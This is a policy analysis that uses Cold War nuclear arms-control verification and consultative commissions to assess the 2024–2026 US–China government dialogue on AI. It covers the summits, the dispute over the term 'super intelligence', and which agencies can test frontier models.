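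By early 1971 the delegations were deadlocked. The Soviets wanted to limit missile defences first, while the Americans wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time. Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise, which their governments announced on 20 May 1971. The delegations would concentrate on a treaty limiting defences and agree on some offensive limits alongside it. Smith learned of the compromise only shortly before the announcement.

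The back channel succeeded because both men spoke for leaders who could change policy, which the officials in the P5 Process cannot do. But Kissinger negotiated without the delegation's experts and left unclear whether the offensive limits would cover submarine-launched missiles. American officials spent much of the next year getting those missiles back into the agreement. The delegations could draft definitions and counting rules but could not break a deadlock between their capitals.

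Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, a day after their governments signed one on avoiding incidents at sea. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction. Each side would check the other with its "national technical means", meaning satellites and other remote sensors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them. Later American–Soviet treaties added data exchanges and on-site inspections (UNIDIR, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control*, 2019).

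### The Standing Consultative Commission

A satellite photograph can show a new silo without revealing what it is for. The ABM Treaty therefore created a Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could ask the other about such ambiguities. The commission also worked out how to dismantle surplus weapons and could consider amendments to the treaty. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy, two secretaries and as many advisers as it wanted. The American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, brought several military officers to a meeting in Geneva in June 1974, according to the minutes in *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974).

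The commission met in private, and neither side could publish its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal's successor, Robert Buchheim, defended this rule at a closed hearing in September 1979, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said that confidentiality had made the exchanges fairly candid, and that congressional committees learned of any specific understandings. Allies knew less than the committees did. A British minister told Parliament in 1986 that Britain took no part and that the proceedings were confidential (Hansard, 1986).

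By the time of Buchheim's testimony, the commission had held 15 sessions and started a sixteenth. In 1974 it had agreed on procedures for dismantling missile launchers and missile defences, and in 1976 on rules for replacing them. In 1977 it carried out the first five-year review of the ABM Treaty. Neither Kissinger nor Dobrynin had the time or staff for such detailed implementation work.

The commission also settled several disputes about compliance in the 1970s. American analysts noticed that the Soviets were digging silos of an unfamiliar design. Soviet officials explained that these were launch-control posts, and Washington dropped the matter in 1977 after further study. The United States complained that the Soviets appeared to be using an air-defence radar during missile tests, a use the ABM Treaty restricted, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviets objected to shelters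 that hid American missile silos during repairs, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

In such cases, a government could change its behaviour without publicly admitting a violation. Secrecy probably helped, but most of the evidence for this comes from the participants. Everard points out in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation* that researchers have only heavily censored documents to work from.

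The commission failed to settle a dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed a country to build new early-warning radars only at its edge and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help direct a nationwide missile defence. American intelligence detected the Krasnoyarsk site in July 1983. General Richard Ellis, by then the American commissioner, asked the Soviets to stop construction. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless", according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

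Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars in Texas and Georgia, as Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported. The accusation was weak because those radars were on the American periphery. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who distrusted arms control, argued that the commission was designed to handle ambiguities, while "the problem is violations" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*).

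Perle had identified a real limit of the commission, which could help a government that wanted to clear up a misunderstanding but had no power over one that denied what satellites could plainly see. According to Everard's *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, Washington had also weakened the commission by giving it much less weight during Reagan's first term than under Carter. The dispute ended only after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. In September 1989 his government agreed to dismantle the radar, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar had violated the treaty.

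### How New START counted warheads

Gorbachev also dropped the long-standing Soviet objection to inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let each side watch the other destroy an entire class of missiles. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons. Its successor, New START, came into force on 5 February 2011. The new monitoring system was cheaper and less complex than the first treaty's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

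New START set three limits for each country:

- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

Under New START, a bomber counted as one warhead by convention, even though it could carry 16 to 20 weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that this was because both countries normally kept those weapons in storage, and inspectors would have found none on the aircraft. For missiles, inspectors counted re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect individual warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere.

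Satellite images cannot show how many re-entry vehicles are under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty combined declarations with spot checks. Twice a year, each country declared how many warheads it had deployed at each missile and submarine base. When inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, their hosts told them how many re-entry vehicles were on each missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect their design, as long as the number remained visible.

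Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. Even a sample of ten missiles a year could expose large-scale cheating. If a country secretly put extra warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles, and inspectors chose missiles at random, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and an 88 per cent chance within two years. If the country overloaded only 1 per cent, the chance in the first year would be about 10 per cent. But that would mean only about five missiles in a force of 500, which would hardly change the military balance.

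By 1 February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications and made 42 data exchanges, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). They exchanged an average of almost six notifications a day, reporting events such as the movement of a missile. All the inspections took place in roughly the first nine years, at about 36 a year, so both countries used nearly their whole quota.

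The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission had met 19 times by then. It did the same kind of work as the Standing Consultative Commission, and the treaty required it to meet at least twice a year. In February 2012, for example, the delegations agreed on how to demonstrate the equipment for playing back missile-test data (*Agreement Number 1*, 2012). The treaty provided for each country to share data from up to five flight tests a year, and the other country had to be able to read the recordings.

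### A dialogue and a treaty in wartime

The two governments agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They still extended the treaty by five years in February 2021. In June, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to begin a separate Strategic Stability Dialogue, which had no limits to administer or data to exchange. Senior diplomats met in Geneva in July and September 2021 and set up two working groups, one on the aims of future arms control and the other on weapons and actions with strategic effects.

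Washington suspended the dialogue when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but New START lasted longer. That spring, the two countries exchanged their usual data, which showed 1,515 deployed American warheads and 1,474 Russian ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. Washington lost little by suspending the dialogue, because the talks had produced nothing that either military relied on. New START gave both militaries information they valued and legally required the two countries to keep supplying it. This suggests that a practical routine can outlast a general discussion, though the P5 Process, which has few such routines, also continued during the war.

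Inspections, the most intrusive part of New START, broke down during the war in Ukraine. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, arguing that visa and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States. The treaty's consultative commission was due to discuss the problem in Egypt that November, but Russian officials called off the session at the last minute on orders from the highest "political level", according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

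Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and a week later Russia stopped sending the notifications it required. The United States rejected the suspension as legally invalid but withheld its own data in response. Under a separate 1988 agreement, both countries had promised to announce missile launches in advance. The United States kept sending those notices, according to the U.S. State Department (2023), and Russia said it would do the same.

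Russia also said it would stay within the numerical limits, but this became harder to check. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but they thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had put its total at 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. That margin was too small for satellites alone to show whether Russia was complying.

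In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. The United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had stopped in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). American diplomats met Russian officials in Geneva later that month to discuss a wider treaty, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that there were still no negotiations in December.

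### What made checking possible

Silos, submarines and bombers are large, expensive and few enough to count. Negotiators chose units they could count with the monitoring tools they had. They began with launchers in 1972 and moved to individual re-entry vehicles once inspectors could get close enough. Underground tests were much harder to limit because monitors first had to distinguish explosions from many other tremors.

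In the early 1960s, the Americans wanted inspectors to gather evidence they could not get otherwise, but the Soviets saw inspectors as spies. By 1972 each country could photograph the other's silos from orbit without permission, so their first limits on missiles required no visits. The photographs also gave their diplomats specific things to ask about in the Standing Consultative Commission.

It is less clear that parity was necessary. The Soviet Union supported a test ban in 1958 while it was behind in weapons technology, so a weaker power will sometimes accept a restriction. But limits on numbers can lock in a disadvantage. Moscow first agreed to such limits after it had roughly caught up, and China still gives its smaller arsenal as a reason for refusing to negotiate. The balance did not have to be exact, since the 1972 freeze left the Soviets with more missile launchers and the Americans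 with more warheads.

Both governments also owned the weapons and ran the bases, so a leader could admit inspectors by ordering the armed forces to let them in. Private companies, by contrast, develop most frontier AI. State ownership made inspections easier to arrange but did not make leaders want them, as the Soviet Union showed by refusing for decades to let inspectors see its missiles.

All four conditions still held in August 2022: missiles could still be counted, satellites had improved, the two arsenals were nearly equal and both governments controlled their own bases. Russia closed its bases to inspectors anyway, because it no longer wanted to cooperate with a country that was arming Ukraine.

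## The American–Chinese government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on artificial intelligence in Geneva in May 2024. The two sides had different aims, as did the two sides at the 1958 Geneva conference on nuclear testing. The 1958 conference still led to formal negotiations within months, but the American and Chinese governments did not hold another session on AI for twenty-eight months.

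### Geneva, May 2024

Two officials led the American delegation: the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry gave the lead to its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs rather than its arms control department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. That choice suggests Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington.

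According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI in detail, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Washington rejected the idea of easing the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, and the meeting made no meaningful progress.

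Asia Society describes the American team less favourably. It says the Geneva talks sorely lacked technical expertise because diplomats and White House staff ran the channel, rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. The two accounts are compatible if the technical experts came as advisers to officials with little power over AI developers.

The Geneva channel and the State Department's envoy post both ended after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this primarily to staffing. But the Biden administration held no second session in the eight months it had left after Geneva, which the change of president cannot explain. Disagreement over the agenda was probably the larger obstacle in those months, since neither delegation had obtained what it wanted at Geneva.

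### The Lima understanding

The first concrete result came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's analysts, writing after the Beijing summit of May 2026, still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still interpret radar data, rank targets or draft the options a leader sees. If an AI warning system mistakenly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, as the two leaders promised, but would base it on AI output that nobody had time to check.

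The two leaders did not set out any way to check the promise either. That matters less than it would for most promises, because a leader who let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons would give up the most important power of the office. Both men had selfish reasons to keep their word, which probably also made the promise easy to agree on.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

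On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. He presented it as cooperation between two major AI powers on developing and governing the technology. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, though Trump and Bessent confirmed the plan informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

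The two governments had again agreed to talk without agreeing on the agenda. Bessent had described the talks as a security measure against third parties, while Guo had described them as a broad conversation about governance. Both governments did worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would exploit AI, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

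By July the two governments had settled little more. Five anonymous sources told Reuters that Bessent would lead the American delegation, according to Quartz (2026), but the place, the other participants and the agenda were still undecided. One source expected China to take another month to decide which ministries should send officials. China reportedly wanted technical rather than political discussions.

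If that report was right, China had reversed its position since Geneva. In 2024 the United States had sent officials responsible for technology, but now it was sending Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department does not usually play a major part in AI policy. Bessent had the job because Trump had already put him in charge of the trade negotiations with China, and the dialogue grew out of those.

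### The first session, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. They talked for about eight hours, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Li Chenggang, a Chinese trade negotiator of similar standing, also took part. All four men work on trade or finance.

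The full delegations met first, and then Bessent and He spoke alone. Yeni Şafak's *US-China economic talks in New York ahead of summit* reported that the day's talks also covered tariffs, critical minerals and Chinese purchases of American farm goods. It is therefore unclear how much of the eight hours the delegations spent on AI.

The Americans proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of incidents such as security threats. "So it's going to be called the US-China AI dialogue," Bessent told reporters, and said the two sides had agreed to meet again. The Chinese account, published by the state news agency Xinhua, described the economic consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive but gave no details of what the delegations had said about AI. China Daily carried the account in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

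Bessent had spoken of setting up a mechanism. Four days later, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the same conversation the first dialogue on AI and said it was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 28 September, the ministry added that He and Bessent had established the dialogue as lead trade negotiators and that the two sides had exchanged views on AI's risks and benefits in the first session, Global Times reported.

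By the Chinese count, the two sides had already held one meeting of the dialogue before the leaders announced it. The White House seems to have counted the same way, since it referred to the November meeting as the next exchange. The first meeting was a modest start, as it was one item in a day of trade negotiations. The only results on AI that the two sides reported from that week's talks were agreements to meet again and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

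### The September summit texts

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then published separate statements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence", a term it said both leaders had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| The dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
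| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | Due by November | In November |
| Incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the agreement on AI in only two sentences, one on the dialogue and its next date and one on the incident channel. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the full Chinese statement on the summit was a page long and gave few details. Neither government explained in its announcement what counts as an incident, and the phrase "risks and benefits" could cover almost any subject, including how China would benefit from better access to chips.

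AI was one item in an eight-point consensus that also covered a new trade council and tariff reductions on about $30 billion of goods. The two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. They therefore kept the AI dialogue under their economic officials and apart from the military talks from the start.

### The dispute over "super intelligence"

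According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump made a weaker claim on social media, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

China neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. It added that the technology was developing and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus. This politely avoided contradicting Trump while China continued to write "artificial intelligence" in Chinese texts. Bessent had himself used "AI" in the dialogue's name less than a week earlier.

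For now the dispute is mostly about etiquette, because American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system that outperforms humans in almost every field. The difference could matter if the two governments ever draft a joint definition of an incident. An accident involving an ordinary coding model would count as a super intelligence incident under the administration's meaning, but might not under the researchers'. The five nuclear powers wrote their glossary partly to avoid this kind of confusion.

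On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral dialogue marked a shift towards the American approach to global AI governance. Guo restated China's support for the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that he also called the dialogue integral to a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Tying the talks to the wider relationship gives Beijing a justification for slowing them if it thinks Washington is treating it unfairly.

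### Bessent's speech and the new chip rules

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We have begun that important work." The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

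He said he expected the two sides to use it to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and ideas on keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He said the leaders' forthcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance this work.

Testing before release is a much more specific subject than risks and benefits. It also differs from the aim Bessent had announced in May, which was to keep models away from criminals. That aim is mainly a question of access and security, while testing deals with what a model can do and how it behaves. In a Caixin commentary of 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had promised only to compare methods, which imposes no duty on any developer.

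At the same dinner, Chinese Ambassador Xie Feng called for cooperation in trade, technology and contacts between the two peoples, and for both sides to manage their differences, according to iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). A sharper Chinese reply came two days later in an editorial in the state newspaper *China Daily*, which supported dialogue on AI but accused Washington of contradicting itself by advocating cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China.

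Chinese officials had raised the same complaint in Geneva two and a half years earlier. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. The new measures also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent advanced chips. Washington evidently did not see the dialogue as a reason to hold back, and Beijing still went ahead with the summit.

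### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

The understanding rests on Bessent's account. The two governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, and the declaration the two leaders signed with Vladimir Putin that day does not mention AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's report on the meeting partly supports his account. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the ministry said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control,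 but did not mention limits on military systems.

Bessent also described the promise in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions would have very different effects. Suppose a commander approves an air campaign, and software then selects 500 targets and orders the strikes. The commander's approval satisfies the last version, but the first would require a human to take part in all 500 decisions. Centrum.cz raised the same question, and American officials had not answered it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

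Armies also have a stronger motive to break this promise than to break the one made in Lima. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds would be involved in the decision without really controlling it.

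The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima one, since nuclear use is only one kind of major military action. But the Lima understanding is firmer, because it is clear which decision it reserves for humans. With Shenzhen, it is unclear whether Trump and Xi agreed on a rule or merely expressed the same opinion. The official who reported it headed a finance ministry, not the armed forces, which would have to receive the promise as orders before it changed anything.

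BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, but does not say what the guardrails were. Trump spoke in Shenzhen against "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that the technology needed watching. In the CNBC interview, a day after the summit, Bessent, the American head of the dialogue, argued that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyber operations.

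### The session due on 27 November

According to the September texts, another session was to take place in November. The Taiwanese outlet *United Daily News* reported that both sides had formally confirmed 27 November and were preparing the session as part of the trade consultations. Their teams had been discussing the agenda and participants in person and online. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month.

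As of 4 December, there was no public report that the session had taken place or produced anything, and neither government had announced a postponement.

The silence is more significant because China publicised a similar meeting that same week. A working group on agriculture, part of the new trade council, met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that the commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, though it had no specific agreements to report. The same ministry had announced the first AI session within four days. If He and Bessent had met on 27 November, a week of silence would have been unusual.

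The promised November session was most likely delayed. Lower-ranking officials may instead have met quietly, or the two governments may count their discussions in Shenzhen as the November exchange, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue. September's is the only confirmed session of the new dialogue so far.

Relations were getting worse. In the last week of November the Trump administration announced plans for new 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods. On 30 November Beijing imposed export controls on some advanced robots, and hours later Washington warned about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

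The Chinese commerce ministry replied on 1 December with a list of grievances, several of them about AI. It objected to American limits on renting computing power abroad and to Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Bessent heads both the Treasury and the American side of the dialogue. He could in principle trade concessions on sanctions for concessions in the talks, but Chinese officials have reason to doubt that he can keep the safety talks separate from economic pressure.

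### The December leaders' meeting

Trump and Xi agreed in September to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which is due to open on 14 December. It would be their fourth meeting of 2026, and they could use it to set a new date for the AI dialogue. Trump told Fox News about two weeks before the summit that Xi would attend and meet him there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

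He was less definite on 4 December. He told reporters that he did not expect Putin to attend the summit and that Russia and China would be represented in some way, the Greek site myportal.gr reported. The remark does not rule out a visit by Xi, but China could also send another official. The trade truce that the two leaders extended in September expires in January, about four weeks after the Miami summit.

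## Format: who takes part, at what level and with what authority

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments put trade and finance officials in charge of their talks on AI, though nothing about the technology required it. Governments setting up a restricted dialogue must decide which states to admit, which officials to send, whether companies may attend and how much to publish.

### Two states, a handful, or a core inside a wider forum

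The case for limiting the dialogue to the United States and China is that only they have authority over both developers near the frontier and the sites those developers need. A third government could delay a meeting or object to the wording of a text, but it could not offer a comparable commitment in return.

The best argument for a handful of members rather than two is that a bilateral dialogue ends as soon as one government withdraws. In 2024 China suspended its nuclear consultation with the United States because of a dispute over Taiwan, but it kept attending the P5 Process, where leaving would also have snubbed Russia, Britain and France.

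Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates would be the obvious additions to an AI group. But Britain and France are American allies, and the Emirati sites need American licences for their chips, so Chinese delegates could reasonably expect to be outnumbered four to one, much as Russian officials already see the three Western nuclear powers as a single bloc.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed that the AI summits have a small core inside a wider forum. The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. The memo's 30 authors include researchers from Chinese institutions and Google DeepMind, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation.

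Under this proposal, a core group of states would discuss how to govern the most advanced AI, and leading companies would attend, possibly as observers. A larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. The memo calls these Track 1 and Track 2, but both are official, whereas "track 2" usually means unofficial meetings of experts. Core members would choose each host two years ahead and set the core group's agenda, while the host would set the larger group's. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits.

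This arrangement is attractive because the core can stay small while everyone else has regular chances to question it. The main difficulty is deciding who belongs in the core. Velasco and colleagues suggest that states could qualify through their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, expert talent or regulation. They list 16 possible members, including Spain, Italy and Australia. If each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all 16 would accept it only 19 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁶), compared with 81 per cent for a core of two.

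A core group can also leave out a government it needs. Britain invited 28 participants, including China, to the Bletchley summit, and Velasco and colleagues note that all of them signed its declaration. The next day, a smaller group of leaders agreed on a further statement about safety testing. That group did not include China, one of the two main host states.

### The London suppliers' group

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology began consulting later that year. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan then met secretly in London to agree on conditions for their sales. By 1977 the group had 15 members. In January 1978 they sent their common guidelines to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which published them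 the following month.

The guidelines listed materials and equipment that members would export only if the buyer accepted international inspections and promised not to build a nuclear explosive. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, two processes that can produce material for weapons. The guidelines were not a treaty, and each government applied them through its own export licences.

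The group chose its members for what they could supply, so it could include Cold War adversaries and France, which had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Secrecy probably helped competing exporters discuss sales without alarming their customers. But the talks did not stop West Germany from agreeing in June 1975 to sell Brazil both sensitive technologies. Importing countries called the group a cartel, and after publishing the guidelines it did not hold another full meeting until 1991.

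Washington and Beijing could follow a similar sequence by working out a definition of an AI incident in private, publishing it, and letting Britain, France and others adopt it. Nuclear export rules would be much harder for them to copy, because a nuclear exporter can refuse the next sale, but a developer can't withhold a model's parameters after publishing them.

### Who can test models and who can make decisions

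Before the September session, Asia Society argued that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to evaluate frontier models have little power. The table applies this distinction between expertise and authority to eight of the bodies involved.

| | What it can test | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Nothing itself | Leads the dialogue; has the president's ear |
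| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Frontier models, with developers' consent | Nothing; it only advises |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Cyber capabilities, in secret | Shares the lead under the June 2026 order |
| US Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological risks, in secret | No control over releases |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Nothing itself; relies on outside experts | Represents China in AI diplomacy |
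| Cyberspace Administration of China | Reviews models with help from technical bodies | Clears generative AI services |
| Chinese industry ministry | Relies on technical institutes | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| CnAISDA | Nothing itself; several members test models | Nothing |

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but all are voluntary. It also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order.

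The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has been running classified tests since April 2024 to find out whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society considers this work a promising basis for technical exchanges, because neither the US nor the Chinese government wants such knowledge to spread. The NSA has more influence in Washington, but Chinese officials would have reason not to describe their models' weaknesses to an intelligence agency with offensive as well as defensive cyber duties.

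President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026. It creates a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the order, the government asks developers of these models for up to 30 days' access before release. Two accounts of CAISI's role differ, but neither puts it in charge. Asia Society describes a testing process that security agencies run in coordination with CAISI. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order does not directly mention testing, gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the US cyber defence agency, and leaves CAISI's parent institute with only a consultative role.

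The order also expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so an American delegation could not promise that every powerful model would undergo government testing before release. The government can, however, restrict access to a model under export-control law, as the Commerce Department did in mid-2026 when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Commerce is responsible for both export controls and CAISI, but the Treasury leads the dialogue, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would need Commerce to supply many of the facts for any serious discussion of testing. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though on 20 November he played them down, according to Reuters.

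China has roughly the opposite problem. The Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments from developers of large language models, and its registration system is the main clearance process for generative AI services. But the agency focuses mainly on online information, public opinion and data. Asia Society finds that no Chinese body both specialises in frontier risks and has authority across the ministries involved.

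The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad, but it lacks the rank and budget to direct the regulators. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), sometimes described as China's counterpart to CAISI, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so American officials would have to deal with individual members. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025.

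If the two governments agreed to test every new frontier model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, Bessent could announce the agreement, but American experts could run the tests only if the developer consented. China's Cyberspace Administration could refuse to register an untested model, but the government would first have to choose a laboratory to do the testing and give it access. Both delegations would therefore need their testers and regulators to approve the wording before anyone signed the agreement.

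### Who should lead the delegations

The best case for trade officials is practical. According to Fudan University, the dialogue moved away from diplomatic and scientific channels because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable way of working. Bessent also has direct access to Trump. He Lifeng, his Chinese counterpart, is a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo, so he outranks anyone the foreign ministry would normally send.

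But He Lifeng's rank does not give him control of AI policy. His responsibilities include finance and trade, while another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology. The Cyberspace Administration answers to a party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior position. Asia Society warns that the most important people on the Chinese side may rarely meet the Americans.

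Using trade negotiators also mixes the safety talks with trade disputes. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump in Shenzhen in November, days after their departments had helped draft new chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A Chinese official discussing a dangerous model with Bessent would be talking to someone partly responsible for those restrictions.

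Arms control officials know how to draft limits and check them. The State Department and China's foreign ministry both have arms control offices, but neither office ran the Geneva talks in 2024. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage because views of the risks differ and the necessary data is lacking. His objection is a strong reason not to put these officials in charge now, but it does not rule out asking their advice.

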